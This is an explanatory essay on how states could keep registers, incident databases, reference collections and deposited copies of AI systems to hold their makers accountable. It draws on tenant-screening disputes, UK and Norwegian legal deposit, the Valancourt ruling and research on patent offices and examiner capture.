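# Public registers, reference collections and incident databases for holding AI systems accountable

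## What records about AI can a state keep, and how do they make anyone answerable?

Governments have long kept records of things that can hurt people, such as drugs, chemicals and nuclear material, and of who is responsible for them. Since about 2019, some have begun to keep similar records about artificial intelligence (AI). A person whom an AI system turns down for a loan or a flat may not know that the system exists or which firm built it, and officials often know little more. Company registration is the simplest precedent. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company that registers must name an agent who can accept legal papers, so anyone with a grievance knows whom to sue.

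### Four kinds of record

A register, which some writers call a registry, is an official list of AI systems, models or agents (AI systems that take actions, such as using websites, with limited human direction). It gives a set list of facts about each one and names whoever answers for it. For example, a city keeps a register if it publishes a page for every algorithm its departments use, with the algorithm's purpose and a contact office.

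A reference collection is a fixed, curated set of materials for checking a system or its output. The materials can be texts, images, test questions, software or stored copies of models. For example, a state laboratory might keep a thousand sample loan applications and run every lending tool on them.

An incident database is a structured collection of reports of harm, failure or near misses (events that caused no harm but foreseeably could have). For example, a hospital might report that a scan-reading program overlooked a tumour, and an office would file the report in the database under the program's name, version and date.

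Lookup services are search tools that return the official record for a name, an identifier or a piece of content. An identifier is a unique label that lets different records refer to the same system, model, agent, flaw or incident. For example, someone could type in the number at the foot of a chatbot's page and get back the maker's name and register entry.

The four work best together, and older industries already combine most of them. McKernon and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) registers medical device makers, collects injury reports in separate databases, gives devices unique identifiers and publishes a searchable list of approved drugs.

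### Accountability as a chain

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition can be tested, and it is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" can mean almost anything good in an institution.

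Bovens insists that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions", though, because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still secure redress, and because bad publicity can end a career. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

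Accountability has six parts: an actor, a forum, a duty to explain, questioning, judgement and consequences. A register supplies the actor's name and part of the explanation. An incident database gives the forum a reason to ask questions, and a reference collection lets it test the answers. A lookup service connects outsiders to all three. No record can supply the duty to explain, which comes from law or sometimes custom, or the judgement and consequences, which come from a body with powers and staff. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which applies Bovens to AI, states that any record can support accountability, provided it helps an actor give an account to a forum. Publication alone does not meet this condition, since nobody in particular has to read what an office publishes.

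Bovens's two-sided relation also leaves out the person harmed. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party, with courts often settling disputes over harm. This matters for AI because the injured person usually has no direct power over the company and needs a regulator or judge to act.

### A refused tenant

Suppose a tenant named Ana applies for a flat. The letting agent enters her details into an AI screening tool, which draws on court records from a data broker and returns a score of 41 out of 100. The landlord's cut-off is 50, so the agent refuses her the same day. The score is low because the tool counted an eviction case that a judge had dismissed, but the agent never opens the underlying record. The agent's reliance on the score is realistic. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* describes an experiment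 with simulated reports in which landlords relied mainly on the score, even though the underlying data often included this kind of context.

Suppose that Ana's country keeps all four kinds of record and that every refusal letter must carry the tool's identifier.

| Record | What Ana learns | What a housing regulator learns | What a court learns | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Who makes the tool, and where to write | Which screening tools are in use, and who answers for each | Whom to summon, and what the maker declared before the dispute | Ana knows only the agent, who blames the software |
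| Incident database | Whether other tenants report refusals over dismissed cases | Whether there is a pattern that justifies an inquiry | Whether the maker had warning of the fault | Each refusal looks like a one-off |
| Reference collection | A published error rate, at most | How the tool scores sample applicants with dismissed cases, next to rival tools | The result of a test that neither side designed | The regulator depends on the maker's own figures |
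| Lookup service | The way from the number on her letter to everything above | Which entry a complaint concerns | Whether the evidence concerns the same version of the tool | The records exist and Ana never finds them |

None of these records contains Ana's own file, with the dismissed case, the 41 and the cut-off. Chappidi and colleagues separate records *about* a system (how people commissioned, built and tested it) from records *from* a system (logs of what it did). Public registers hold records about systems, while Ana's file consists of logs that the vendor and the agent hold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar line by audience: system documentation is for regulators and auditors, an explanation of the single decision is for the affected person, and aggregate results are for the public. If a state wants Ana to be able to dispute her score, it also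 has to give her a right to her file.

Even with the file, a person may be unable to challenge a decision. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, separates understanding a decision from being able to challenge it, and lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may get no reason for the decision, no evidence with which to check the reason, no forum for the challenge, or a forum with no standards for deciding. Even if she wins, the record may go uncorrected. Public records help with the first two points and hardly at all with the rest. Stewart proposes to address the lack of evidence with a right to rerun the system with changed inputs, so that Ana could ask for her score without the eviction case and see whether it clears 50. In Stewart's count of court and regulatory cases about algorithms, challengers with access to evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without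 it won 1 of 11. One researcher coded all the cases, and challengers probably obtain evidence more often when their cases are strong, so I read the gap as a sign of where challenges stall, not as an estimate of what access would achieve.

A dispute much like Ana's has already taken place in the United States. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, rejected him because of a report from CrimSAFE, a screening product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The Second Circuit's appeal opinion, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), describes what followed. Arroyo did not learn until December that the cause was a pending shoplifting charge, which was later withdrawn. The manager told the state's human rights commission that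 it did not know the details because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. When Arroyo asked CoreLogic for the file, it first demanded a power of attorney, which her son lacked the capacity to sign, and then a guardianship certificate with a visible seal, which her copies did not show.

The court ruled for CoreLogic in February 2026. It held that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, because the manager had set the criteria and made the decision. It also held that the housing group suing alongside Arroyo had no standing (the right to bring the case), because an organisation cannot gain standing by spending money on a cause.

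A register would have told Arroyo very little, since the on-site property manager had already given her CoreLogic's telephone number. She lacked the file and a rule that made the vendor answer for its part. Her son got the flat in June 2017, ten days after the state commission held a hearing.

Bovens calls the difficulty of finding the responsible person among many contributors the problem of many hands. He was writing about officials in large public bodies, but the idea fits screening software well. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses CrimSAFE to show how landlords, software firms and data brokers divide responsibility so that applicants can find nobody to answer them. SafeRent, another screening company, also argued that landlords made the final decision, but a judge let the discrimination claims go ahead despite this argument, Fortune (2024) reported. SafeRent then settled, agreeing to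 leave its score off some reports, including those on applicants with housing vouchers, and to accept outside validation of any new score. The settlement left open whether a vendor that computes a score is liable where a vendor that filters records by the landlord's criteria is not, a question only legislators and judges can resolve.

### Why keep a shared record at all

Even if so much depends on law and regulators, there are three good arguments for keeping a shared record rather than leaving companies to keep their own files and demanding them when something goes wrong.

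Common identifiers are the most practical of them. US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, but the files don't give each system a permanent identifier. To track systems over time, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, had to match titles, score the remaining pairs for similarity and review the most likely matches by hand. They found 1,332 matches between the 2,133 entries for 2024 and the 3,611 for 2025. They could not tell whether the other entries were new, discontinued or renamed. A permanent number for each system would have spared them most of this work.

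Comparing AI systems across firms can help people prove discrimination. Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*, explain how US employment discrimination cases proceed. The worker shows that a practice harms one group more, the employer replies that the business needs it, and the worker must then point to an alternative that meets the need with less harm. Workers almost never can, because they have no information about alternatives. To remedy this, Grabowicz and colleagues propose a public register that groups systems by intended use and reports the same measures for each. A tenant alleging discrimination could likewise point to a rival tool that predicts unpaid rent as well but refuses fewer people like her.

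The other argument for state records is that they can outlast a company's own. Nearly ten years passed between Mikhail Arroyo's rejection and the appeal ruling. In that time a software firm can change hands, retire a product or close, and its files may be lost. A state record solves this only if the office keeps old versions. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) examines a proposal for a German national register that would time-stamp and preserve every change for this reason.

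One valid objection to registers is that listing a system does not mean anyone has inspected it. The FDA warns in *Important Reminders about Registration and Listing* that an entry in its device database does not denote approval, clearance or authorisation. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) classes any suggestion to the contrary as misbranding. Legislators did not initially write such a rule for AI registers, and Peljto and colleagues report a recurring worry among scholars that the mere existence of a register creates a false impression of oversight.

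McKernon and colleagues want a register of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), without licences or mandatory standards, as a base for later rules. I think that is a fair reason to start with a register, but not to stop there. A government can also require testing as part of the filing. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, China's original algorithm registration is largely a formality, but its later filing for generative AI models involves several rounds of direct testing by the authorities.

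### Who keeps the record, and five questions to ask of it

States can keep records themselves or get others to do it. In a state-operated service, a public body collects, stores and publishes the entries. McKernon and colleagues favour this for AI models, because outsourcing invites conflicts of interest and leaves the government without expertise of its own. In a state-funded, contractor-run service, a ministry pays, say, a university or non-profit to do the work. This can bring in expertise quickly, but the record's future then depends on the next contract.

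Companies must keep state-mandated, privately held records themselves and hand them over when an authority asks. The EU AI Act requires this for the logs and technical documents of high-risk systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas or as a safety component of a regulated product. Ana's file would be a record of this type. The quality of such records depends on the company's staff. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that some employees resisted the record-keeping that accountability rules had brought into their work.

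Some records are voluntary, meaning no law requires them. Model cards, the short documents in which developers describe how they built and tested a model, began this way. Governments can also run voluntary registers. The first city registers, in Amsterdam and Helsinki, were public services that departments could choose to join.

Five questions bring out how such services differ.

1. Who must file? A duty without a penalty is close to an invitation. McKernon and colleagues propose fines in proportion to turnover and, as the main lever, a rule that businesses may use only registered models, so that a developer who fails to register loses customers.
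2. What stays out? The difference between what a record is meant to contain and what it does contain is its coverage gap. Definitions cause some of it, since a simple scoring formula may fall outside the legal meaning of "AI". Choice causes more: Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, found no welfare or policing systems in the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. The categories themselves matter too, because, as *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) argues, they determine which systems and properties officials can see at all.
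3. Who may look? Some entries would help attackers or competitors, and McKernon and colleagues would keep most of a model register confidential, with a small searchable part for the public. Ana could use only that part.
4. Who pays? Even if companies file for nothing, an office needs staff to chase late entries, correct errors and answer queries. Whoever provides the money can also withdraw it.
5. Who controls it? Capture is the steering of a public body towards the interests of those it oversees, or of the government of the day, and away from its public purpose. Grabowicz and colleagues prefer a regulatory office to an industry consortium because business priorities do not always match the public interest. Governments have interests as well. US agencies classify their own systems for the federal inventory, and Das and colleagues found that 44 of the 272 uses that agencies had marked as affecting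 rights or safety in 2024 fell outside the new "high-impact" category a year later. For those 44, the agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals.

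## Can a state demand copies and let the public read them? The case of legal deposit

A register entry only describes an AI system, and once the maker withdraws the product, that description may be all that outsiders have. A state that wants to preserve the system itself needs a copy. States have demanded copies of books for centuries through legal deposit, which requires anyone who publishes a work to give a copy to a national library or similar institution to keep permanently. England has had such a law since 1662. Legal deposit offers long experience of compelling private firms to hand over copies and deciding who may see them, though it is not an accountability scheme, since librarians do not ask publishers to justify their books.

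### From the publisher to the reading room

Under the *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003*, anyone who publishes a printed work in the UK must send the British Library a copy within a month, at their own expense. Five other libraries (the national libraries of Scotland and Wales, the Bodleian in Oxford, Cambridge University Library and Trinity College Dublin) can each ask for a copy within a year. If a publisher fails to deliver, the library can ask a county court to order delivery. The court may instead order a payment, up to the cost of making good the failure, but the Act sets no fine. Even so, the *Joint Collecting Framework for Legal Deposit 2023-2030* of the legal deposit libraries of the UK and Ireland describes the system as largely successful in its aim of collecting everything published, though this is the libraries' assessment of their own work.

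Since April 2013 the duty has also covered digital works, under *The Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013*. A library can agree a delivery method with the publisher. Without an agreement, it collects online works with a web harvester, a program that requests and stores a site's pages. The library can collect pages behind a login if it gives a month's notice. The rules exclude works that consist only of sound or film, and works that contain personal data and are available only to a restricted group. Each year the libraries copy every British website they can identify, at least four million, according to the British Library's *Legal deposit and web archiving*.

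Staff then catalogue and preserve the works. The libraries never dispose of deposited material, though they may move it to a new format. By April 2023, ten years of digital deposit had brought in more than 10 million journal articles, nearly 800,000 books and 1.3 petabytes of web data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), according to the Bodleian Libraries' *Everything Forever*. About half of the books and journal titles that publishers deposit now arrive in digital form. However, the libraries admit to long waits in processing new digital material, and they cannot yet collect some social media or constantly changing databases.

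Access is much narrower than collection. Anyone can search the catalogue from home, but readers must go to one of the six libraries to open a digital work, and each library may show a given work on only one terminal at a time. If opening a work would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, the owner can ask a library to withhold it for up to three years, and can renew the request. Readers may not download works or photograph the screen, according to the British Library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026). These limits have a legal basis, since ministers may not make digital deposit rules that unreasonably prejudice publishers. The libraries report that restrictions on the web archive push researchers towards collections abroad.

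Norway has opened far more. *A National Library, Language Models and Recilience* (Brygfjeld, 2025) gives the figures for the National Library of Norway, which Brygfjeld advises on AI.

| Type of material | Share in digital form | Share open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 95% | 49% |
| Newspapers | 85% | 79% |
| Moving images | 22% | 10% |

Publishers sent the National Library of Norway 6,000 books as files in 2024, more than half of all those published that year, according to its *NB Annual Report 2024* (2025). The library scans the rest. But digitising a collection does not necessarily open it to the public. Nearly half of the nation's books exist as files that the general public cannot open.

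Other countries differ on what to demand. *Digital Legal Deposit in Selected Jurisdictions* (Roudik, Buchanan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 15 countries and found that digital deposit was compulsory in all but Italy and the Netherlands. French law covered software and databases. The Dutch national library did not collect apps, games or databases because they change so often. Most countries expected publishers to deliver copies for free, but Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea allowed them to reclaim their expenses.

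### The small press that refused

In *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick B. Garland* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered whether a government may demand copies without paying for them. Chief Judge Srinivasan's opinion describes Valancourt as a two-person business that publishes rare and out-of-print fiction from its founder's home in Richmond, Virginia, and prints each copy to order.

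In June 2018 the US Copyright Office wrote to Valancourt demanding one copy each of 341 books for the Library of Congress. The penalty for refusing was up to $250 per book plus the books' retail price, and a further $2,500 for wilful or repeated refusal. Valancourt answered the next day that it could not afford to print the books, which would cost more than $2,500, and offered to sell them to the government at cost. The Office cut the list to 240 because some of the books were wholly in the public domain, but it still demanded the rest, so Valancourt faced up to $60,000 in per-book fines.

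Valancourt sued, arguing that the demand for its books violated the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The government replied that deposit was part of a bargain in which authors give the library copies in exchange for copyright. A trial judge agreed with the government in 2021.

The appeals court reversed that decision in August 2023. It accepted that a state can ask for property in exchange for a benefit, and it compared two Supreme Court cases to find the limit. In *Monsanto*, pesticide makers had to disclose trade secrets to get a licence to sell their products. The Supreme Court allowed this because the licence was a valuable benefit that the companies chose to seek. In *Horne*, raisin growers had to hand over part of their crop. The government argued that they got the right to sell the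 rest in return, but the Court held that selling one's own produce is an ordinary use of property, not a special benefit.

Copyright once worked like the pesticide licence. The first US copyright law, in 1790, required authors to deposit a copy to gain protection, and under the 1909 law an author who ignored a demand for copies lost copyright. Since the 1976 Act, copyright has begun automatically when an author writes the work down, and an author who refuses to deposit copies keeps it. A 1988 law also removed the need for a copyright notice, to comply with an international treaty that bars such formalities. So Valancourt received no new benefit in exchange for its books, and the demand was a taking.

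The government also argued that Valancourt could have avoided the deposit requirement by giving up its copyrights. Srinivasan rejected this because the option did not appear in any statute, rule or letter. The only published guidance on abandoning copyright listed a $125 fee.

The ruling is also narrow because it covers only physical books and the Copyright Office's treatment of one publisher. During the lawsuit the Office offered to accept electronic files instead, but the court declined to decide whether the Office could demand them. The court also did not decide whether a free and well-known way to give up copyright would stop the scheme from being a taking, and it did not rule on Valancourt's free speech claim. Deposit continues through voluntary copyright registration, which brings in about half a million works a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Finds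 Mandatory Copyright Deposit Requirement an Unconstitutional Taking* (2023).

### Could Congress demand copies of AI models?

Suppose Congress ordered every developer to deposit its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers. A developer could send a copy and keep the original, whereas Valancourt would have had to print and give away 240 physical books. This difference helps the government, because the appeals court stressed that depositors lose every right in the copies they hand over. The trial judge in the same case thought it "not at all clear" how the law on takings applies to digital copies.

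Developers would reply that weights are valuable largely because competitors do not have them, and *Monsanto* treated trade secrets as property. If Congress simply ordered deposit and fined developers who refused, they could therefore make the argument that won in *Valancourt*. The requirement would be easier to defend as a condition of a licence to sell the most capable models, as with pesticides. Courts would then have to decide whether selling an AI model is more like selling a dangerous chemical, which needs permission, or more like selling raisins. Neither precedent settles that, and the answer probably depends on how much danger Congress can show.

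The Congressional Research Service lists three ways to fix book deposit, and some would suit AI better than others. Congress could attach a benefit to deposit, such as higher damages in copyright suits. For AI, a natural counterpart would be eligibility for federal contracts. Congress could instead let owners avoid the duty by giving up copyright, but an AI developer has no obvious equivalent short of withdrawing the model. Finally, Congress could pay for the copies. Copying a file costs almost nothing, but developers would surely seek compensation for the risk that the government lets the file leak.

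### The attack on the British Library

That risk became real at the British Library on 28 October 2023, when staff were locked out of their network. A criminal gang called Rhysida had copied about 600 gigabytes of files, including personal data of staff and users, and had encrypted or destroyed many of the servers. According to the library's own review, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), the gang probably got in through a remote-access server that did not require a second proof of identity at login. The library refused to pay a ransom, and the gang published the data online.

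The collections survived because the library had secure copies of all its digital holdings, but it had nothing to restore them onto. Much of its software was too old to run on new, secure machines, so engineers had to rebuild the systems from scratch. Readers at the other five libraries also lost access to digital deposits, because they reach them through the British Library's systems.

In June 2024 the library expected to restore a first stage of access by August (Westmore, 2024, *Restoring access to Electronic Legal Deposit*). An interim system later restored e-books and e-journals to readers in Cambridge. The British Library's readers had to wait until 9 April 2026, almost two and a half years after the attack, and could then see only items from before October 2023. The web archive returned on 26 October 2026, two days short of three years after the attack, with nothing captured after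 December 2022 (British Library, 2026, *UK Web Archive restored*). Curators had kept collecting new sites on rented cloud servers during the outage, so the loss was mainly of access (Bingham, 2026, *The UK Web Archive*).

Lack of money contributed to this. After 2013 the library paid for its digital duties from its core budget, so it kept some old systems running longer than planned. According to its review, these systems were the main reason the recovery took so long. The library is still under financial pressure. Government funding is a third lower in real terms than in 2010, and the library expects to overspend its income by about £7 million this year, according to the British Library's *Our new strategy and future services* (2026). A government that requires an office to collect material without funding its protection should expect similar problems.

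Theft of the deposited copies would be more dangerous with AI models than with books. The gang did not need to steal e-books to do its damage, and a stolen e-book would have harmed few people. Stolen weights could let a criminal run a powerful model without its maker's safeguards, and nobody can call back a copied file. Keeping copies in six libraries helps protect a book from fire, but doing the same with weights would increase the risk of theft by giving thieves six places to try.

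### What a deposit of AI would have to contain

Lawmakers wrote the British rules for e-books, journals and websites, and the rules would miss most of what matters in AI. The duty covers published works, in the medium of publication. A model that anyone can download arguably counts. But a company that sells access to a chatbot publishes only the web page and keeps the weights on its own servers, so a web crawler would collect the page without the model. An AI deposit law would need to apply when a company puts a model into use, whether or not it publishes the weights.

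Versions are also a difficulty, because the 2003 Act exempts a work that is substantially the same as one already published. That is sensible for reprints, but developers often change a model while keeping its name, and a small change in training can alter whom a screening tool rejects. The Dutch library's reason for leaving out apps applies even more strongly to models. A workable rule might require a new deposit whenever the developer changes the weights of a model in use, and a dated record of smaller changes.

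The weights alone would not reproduce what a user saw. Companies usually place hidden instructions for the model in front of each conversation, and many systems also draw on outside data. In the earlier example, a copy of the tenant-screening model would not explain Ana's score of 41 without the court records that the data broker supplied. The British rules offer a useful guide for the software, because a publisher who delivers a digital work must include any program or information needed to open it. For AI that would mean the code that runs the model, its settings and its instructions. The library would also need suitable computers.

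Storing old models would be easier and far cheaper than testing them, since testing requires someone to keep machines and engineers ready to run them. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, so 500 such models would fill a petabyte. The British Library's whole collection already grows by nearly that much every year, according to the library's *Growing Knowledge* (2026).

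Delayed opening could protect trade secrets, and patent law offers a precedent in the micro-organisms that inventors deposit with specialised collections. The office could immediately publish a catalogue entry with the model's name, version and date, and keep the copy itself closed except to regulators and courts. The British rules show two problems with this approach. If owners can renew a withholding period, it may never end, especially as a model can remain dangerous after it loses its commercial value. And although a library may supply a copy for use in court, the copy must be on paper unless the copyright owner agrees to another medium. A printout of a model's trillion numbers would be useless, so an AI law would have to give courts a right to have the model run.

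A cheaper but partial alternative is for the developer to keep the weights and deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. If a dispute arose years later, a court could check that the model the company handed over was the one it had used. The state would hold no weights for anyone to steal, but the method depends on the company surviving and keeping the file. For most systems this seems a better starting point than a national vault, which could be reserved for the few models whose loss would matter most.

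### When the library builds models itself

At least one of the national libraries, which might seem the obvious keepers of such a vault, is now also an AI developer. Norway's library opened an AI laboratory in 2018, and in 2025 the government gave it the job of supplying free language models in Norwegian and in minority languages such as Sami. The funding covers computing power and 10 to 12 new posts in a team of about 20. The argument for this role is that commercial models work best in large languages, and the library has the material needed to train models for small ones after two decades of digitising its collection. In its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, the National Library of Norway says it expects the next models to perform far better and to understand Norwegian and Sami better.

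Publishers deposit books because the law requires it for preservation, and they might not agree to their use as training data. Norway's Ministry of Culture asked the library to measure how much copyrighted material improves Norwegian models and to draft a scheme for paying rights holders. Researchers there trained models on different mixtures of books and newspapers and compared them on 28 language tasks, and the library began formal negotiations with rights holders in early 2025. British rules are stricter. A deposit library may use digital deposits for its own non-commercial research, which would hardly cover releasing a model that others may use for any purpose.

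Paying publishers settles their complaint, but the library would still not be a neutral keeper of other developers' models. Its staff would hold the private weights of companies whose products compete with their own, and the library's models would belong in the same store. However, the 20 people in Norway have skills that a vault would need and few public bodies have. A government could get both neutrality and those skills by placing the vault under a separate authority, with its own budget and a ban on using deposits for training. That authority could borrow the library's engineers when a court needs an old model to be run.

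## Does publishing technical disclosures help, and can the office stay impartial? The case of patents

Unlike deposit libraries, which get their copies by order, patent offices get their documents through an exchange. An inventor explains in writing how an invention works and in return receives a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling it, in most countries for up to 20 years from filing. The US Supreme Court has described disclosure as the "quid pro quo of the right to exclude". Patent offices therefore hold a large public store of technical facts that firms would often rather keep to themselves, and an AI register would need a similar store. Economists have also measured how well the staff who judge firms' filings resist pressure.

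### From application to public record

A patent application contains a description of the invention and a set of claims, the numbered sentences that define what others may not copy. The US Patent and Trademark Office first sends each application to an "art unit", a group of examiners who cover one narrow field. For example, three neighbouring units handle data storage systems, and one deals only with the mechanical parts of disk drives. Patent offices also mark documents with codes from an international classification, so a search for one code finds similar inventions even if their inventors gave them different names.

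An examiner then searches the prior art, meaning earlier patents, articles and products, to decide whether the invention is new and more than an obvious step. Examiners usually reject some claims at first, giving reasons, and the applicant can narrow the claims and try again. Wasserman (2019), in *Promoting the Useful Arts*, told a US Senate subcommittee that examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application and must grant it unless they can set out reasons against it. As examiners climb the pay scale, the office halves the hours it allows them per application, and the shorter time raises their grant rates by 13 to 29 percent.

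Most patent offices publish an application 18 months after the first filing, even if they later refuse it. The United States has done so only since late 2000, and it still lets applicants opt out if they do not seek patents abroad. Anyone can search the documents for free on the offices' websites or on Google Patents. For most US applications, readers can also see the examiner's objections and the applicant's replies, which show the reasons for the decision.

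### When words are not enough

Some inventions cannot be reproduced from a written description alone. A biologist who finds a useful strain of bacteria in a soil sample, for example, cannot write instructions that would lead another laboratory to the same strain. Patent offices therefore let such inventors deposit a living sample with a specialised collection and cite the deposit number in the application. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, a single deposit in any recognised collection counts in all of the roughly 90 member states.

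The collection tests whether the sample is alive and stores it for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for it. The depositor pays a single storage fee at the start for the whole period. Patent law determines who may have a sample and when. In Europe, anyone may request a sample once the office has published the application, but the applicant can limit access to an independent expert until the office grants the patent. In the United States, the restrictions end when the patent is granted.

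AI models raise the same difficulty. Two teams that follow the same published training method will end up with different weights, so a court could not use a description to recover the exact model that scored Ana, the tenant in the earlier example. It could recover the model from a deposited copy, and much of the treaty could apply to such deposits.

| Point of comparison | Micro-organism | AI model |
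|---|---|---|
| What the keeper can check | That the sample is alive | That the file runs and reproduces some recorded answers |
| Proof that a replacement is the same | The depositor's signed statement | A hash of the original file |
| What a user of the sample needs | An ordinary laboratory | For the largest models, many expensive chips |
| The owner's protection after release | The patent | Mainly secrecy, which release destroys |

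Bacteria and files are both easy to copy, but their owners are protected differently. The inventor of a strain can tolerate its release because a competitor who sells products made with it infringes the patent. A developer that relies on secrecy has no such right.

The European rule about experts offers a way around this. An independent specialist, under a duty not to pass the model on, could do the rerun Stewart proposes and report the new score to Ana, so neither she nor the vendor's competitors would receive the weights.

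### What the patent libraries changed

Some legal scholars doubt that inventors learn much from patents. Lawyers can draft them to reveal as little as possible, and US inventors have a reason not to read others' patents, because knowing about a patent can make infringing it wilful, which courts may punish more heavily. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) tested whether inventors learn from patents by studying a period when patents became much easier to access in some places than in others.

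Before the internet, people outside Washington had to go to a patent library to read full patent documents and use the tools to search them. The country had 20 of these libraries in 1975. The patent office then set out to have at least one in every state, and it reached that goal in 1997. To become a patent library, an existing library made room for 20 years of patents, trained staff to help with searches and let the public in free. Patent rights apply nationally, so a new library made patents easier for local people to read without changing anyone's rights.

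Furman and colleagues compared 45 of the new patent libraries with 267 other libraries in the same states that already kept federal government documents. They counted successful patent applications by inventors within 15 miles of each library, for five years before and five years after each opening. Before the openings, patenting in the two sets of regions moved in parallel. Afterwards, inventors near a new patent library filed 3.2 more successful applications a year per 100,000 people than those in the comparison regions, an increase of 18 percent. Other ways of choosing the comparison regions gave increases of 8 to 20 percent. The effect was weaker beyond 15 miles and absent beyond 50.

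Furman and colleagues attribute the libraries' effect on patenting to the technical content of the patents, rather than to other possible causes such as libraries showing people how the patent system works or bringing future partners together. One reason is that the increase was largest in chemistry, where a patent prints the exact structure of a molecule. Inventors in an earlier survey said that reading patents saved them 25 hours in chemistry and only three in electrical engineering. The wording of the new patents also supports this explanation. More than half of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the region but already in use elsewhere in the country, while patents with only locally familiar words did not rise significantly. Established teams of inventors also gained about as much as new ones, which would be odd if the libraries had worked mainly as meeting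 places.

The weak point in the design is that libraries applied to join the scheme, so a librarian who foresaw a local boom could have applied just before it. This would have taken remarkable timing, and librarians gave other reasons for applying, such as an annual training trip to Washington. A larger uncertainty is whether making patents easier to read increases invention across a whole country, because firms may do less research if rivals can learn from it sooner.

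The libraries cost little to run. In a small survey from the early 1990s, the average library spent about $57,000 a year on patent services, including salaries, and earned about $7,000 from them. The library paid the difference, even though the wider region benefited.

Living near a patent library stopped mattering once patents were online. According to the law blog Written Description (2018), the patent library in Sunnyvale, California, was never empty, and most of its users were individual inventors avoiding the fees of commercial databases. It closed at the end of 2017, after free websites and a new patent office branch in San José had drawn its visitors away. The remaining libraries mostly help people with difficult searches. Furman and colleagues see the issue today as whether the documents contain real technical information and whether search tools can find it.

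An AI register would be online from the start, so its usefulness would depend on how exact its entries were. A reader would learn little from an entry stating that a tool "uses machine learning to assess applicants". An entry listing the inputs, the cut-off and the error rates for each group would come closer to the precision of a chemical formula.

### Examiners and their next employers

Patent examiners have wide discretion because busy supervisors tend to approve their decisions with little scrutiny. After two years they earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a law firm may offer a former examiner with a law degree a starting salary of up to $160,000. Many examiners leave for the firms whose applications they used to judge.

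Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million US applications to the examiners who decided them, and used the official rosters of patent lawyers and agents to trace where departing examiners went. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The paper's 2024 revision reports the same estimate.

Such a gap could have innocent explanations. Examiners who leave might be generous to everybody, or the firms that hire them might write better applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann allowed for both by comparing how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm. Examiners also have little chance to pick out easy cases from firms they like, because the office allocates applications within each unit more or less at random.

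An examiner may instead have come to admire a firm that happened to send good work, and then applied there, which is harder to rule out. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but had offices near the one that did. An examiner who hopes to live in Chicago has a reason to please every patent firm there. Examiners granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to firms in the same postcode as their future employer. Those who later left were also more lenient towards firms near their old universities, which they had chosen before they joined the office, while examiners who stayed were not. The advantage for future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private hiring, against 7.4 in weak years.

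These patents were also of lower quality by a common but rough measure, as later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often. This would not have happened if the examiners had merely been recognising good work.

Tabakovic and Wollmann think this can happen without a deal, because it is enough for examiners to avoid annoying people they may soon ask for a job. The evidence of bias is strong, but it concerns a small part of the office's work. Examiners who later left decided 7 percent of the applications, and only some of those came from their future employers. The patents they granted to other firms drew more citations than their colleagues' patents, so the office could lose good staff if such moves were banned, and Tabakovic and Wollmann stop short of recommending a waiting period. Research on other regulators has often found no such effect. For example, law firms that defend companies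 against the US Securities and Exchange Commission tend to hire its tougher lawyers.

In a summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that the bias is probably worse at many other agencies, because patent examiners' pay is relatively close to what patent firms offer. The gap between a government AI tester's salary and an AI company's offer is much wider. The risk also depends on what staff decide, since an official who determines whether a system counts as high-risk or has passed a test has much more to offer a prospective employer than a clerk who only lists systems.

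### An office that earns more when it says yes

The way an office is funded can bias its decisions even if no examiner wants another job. Until 1991 fees covered about half of the US patent office's costs, and Congress then made the office rely almost entirely on them. In 2011 the average examination cost the office about $3,600, but a large company paid $1,090 for it. If the office granted the patent, the company paid another $1,510, and then up to $7,570 in renewal fees over the patent's life. Small firms and individuals paid half. The office therefore lost money on refusals and made it back on patents that owners renewed.

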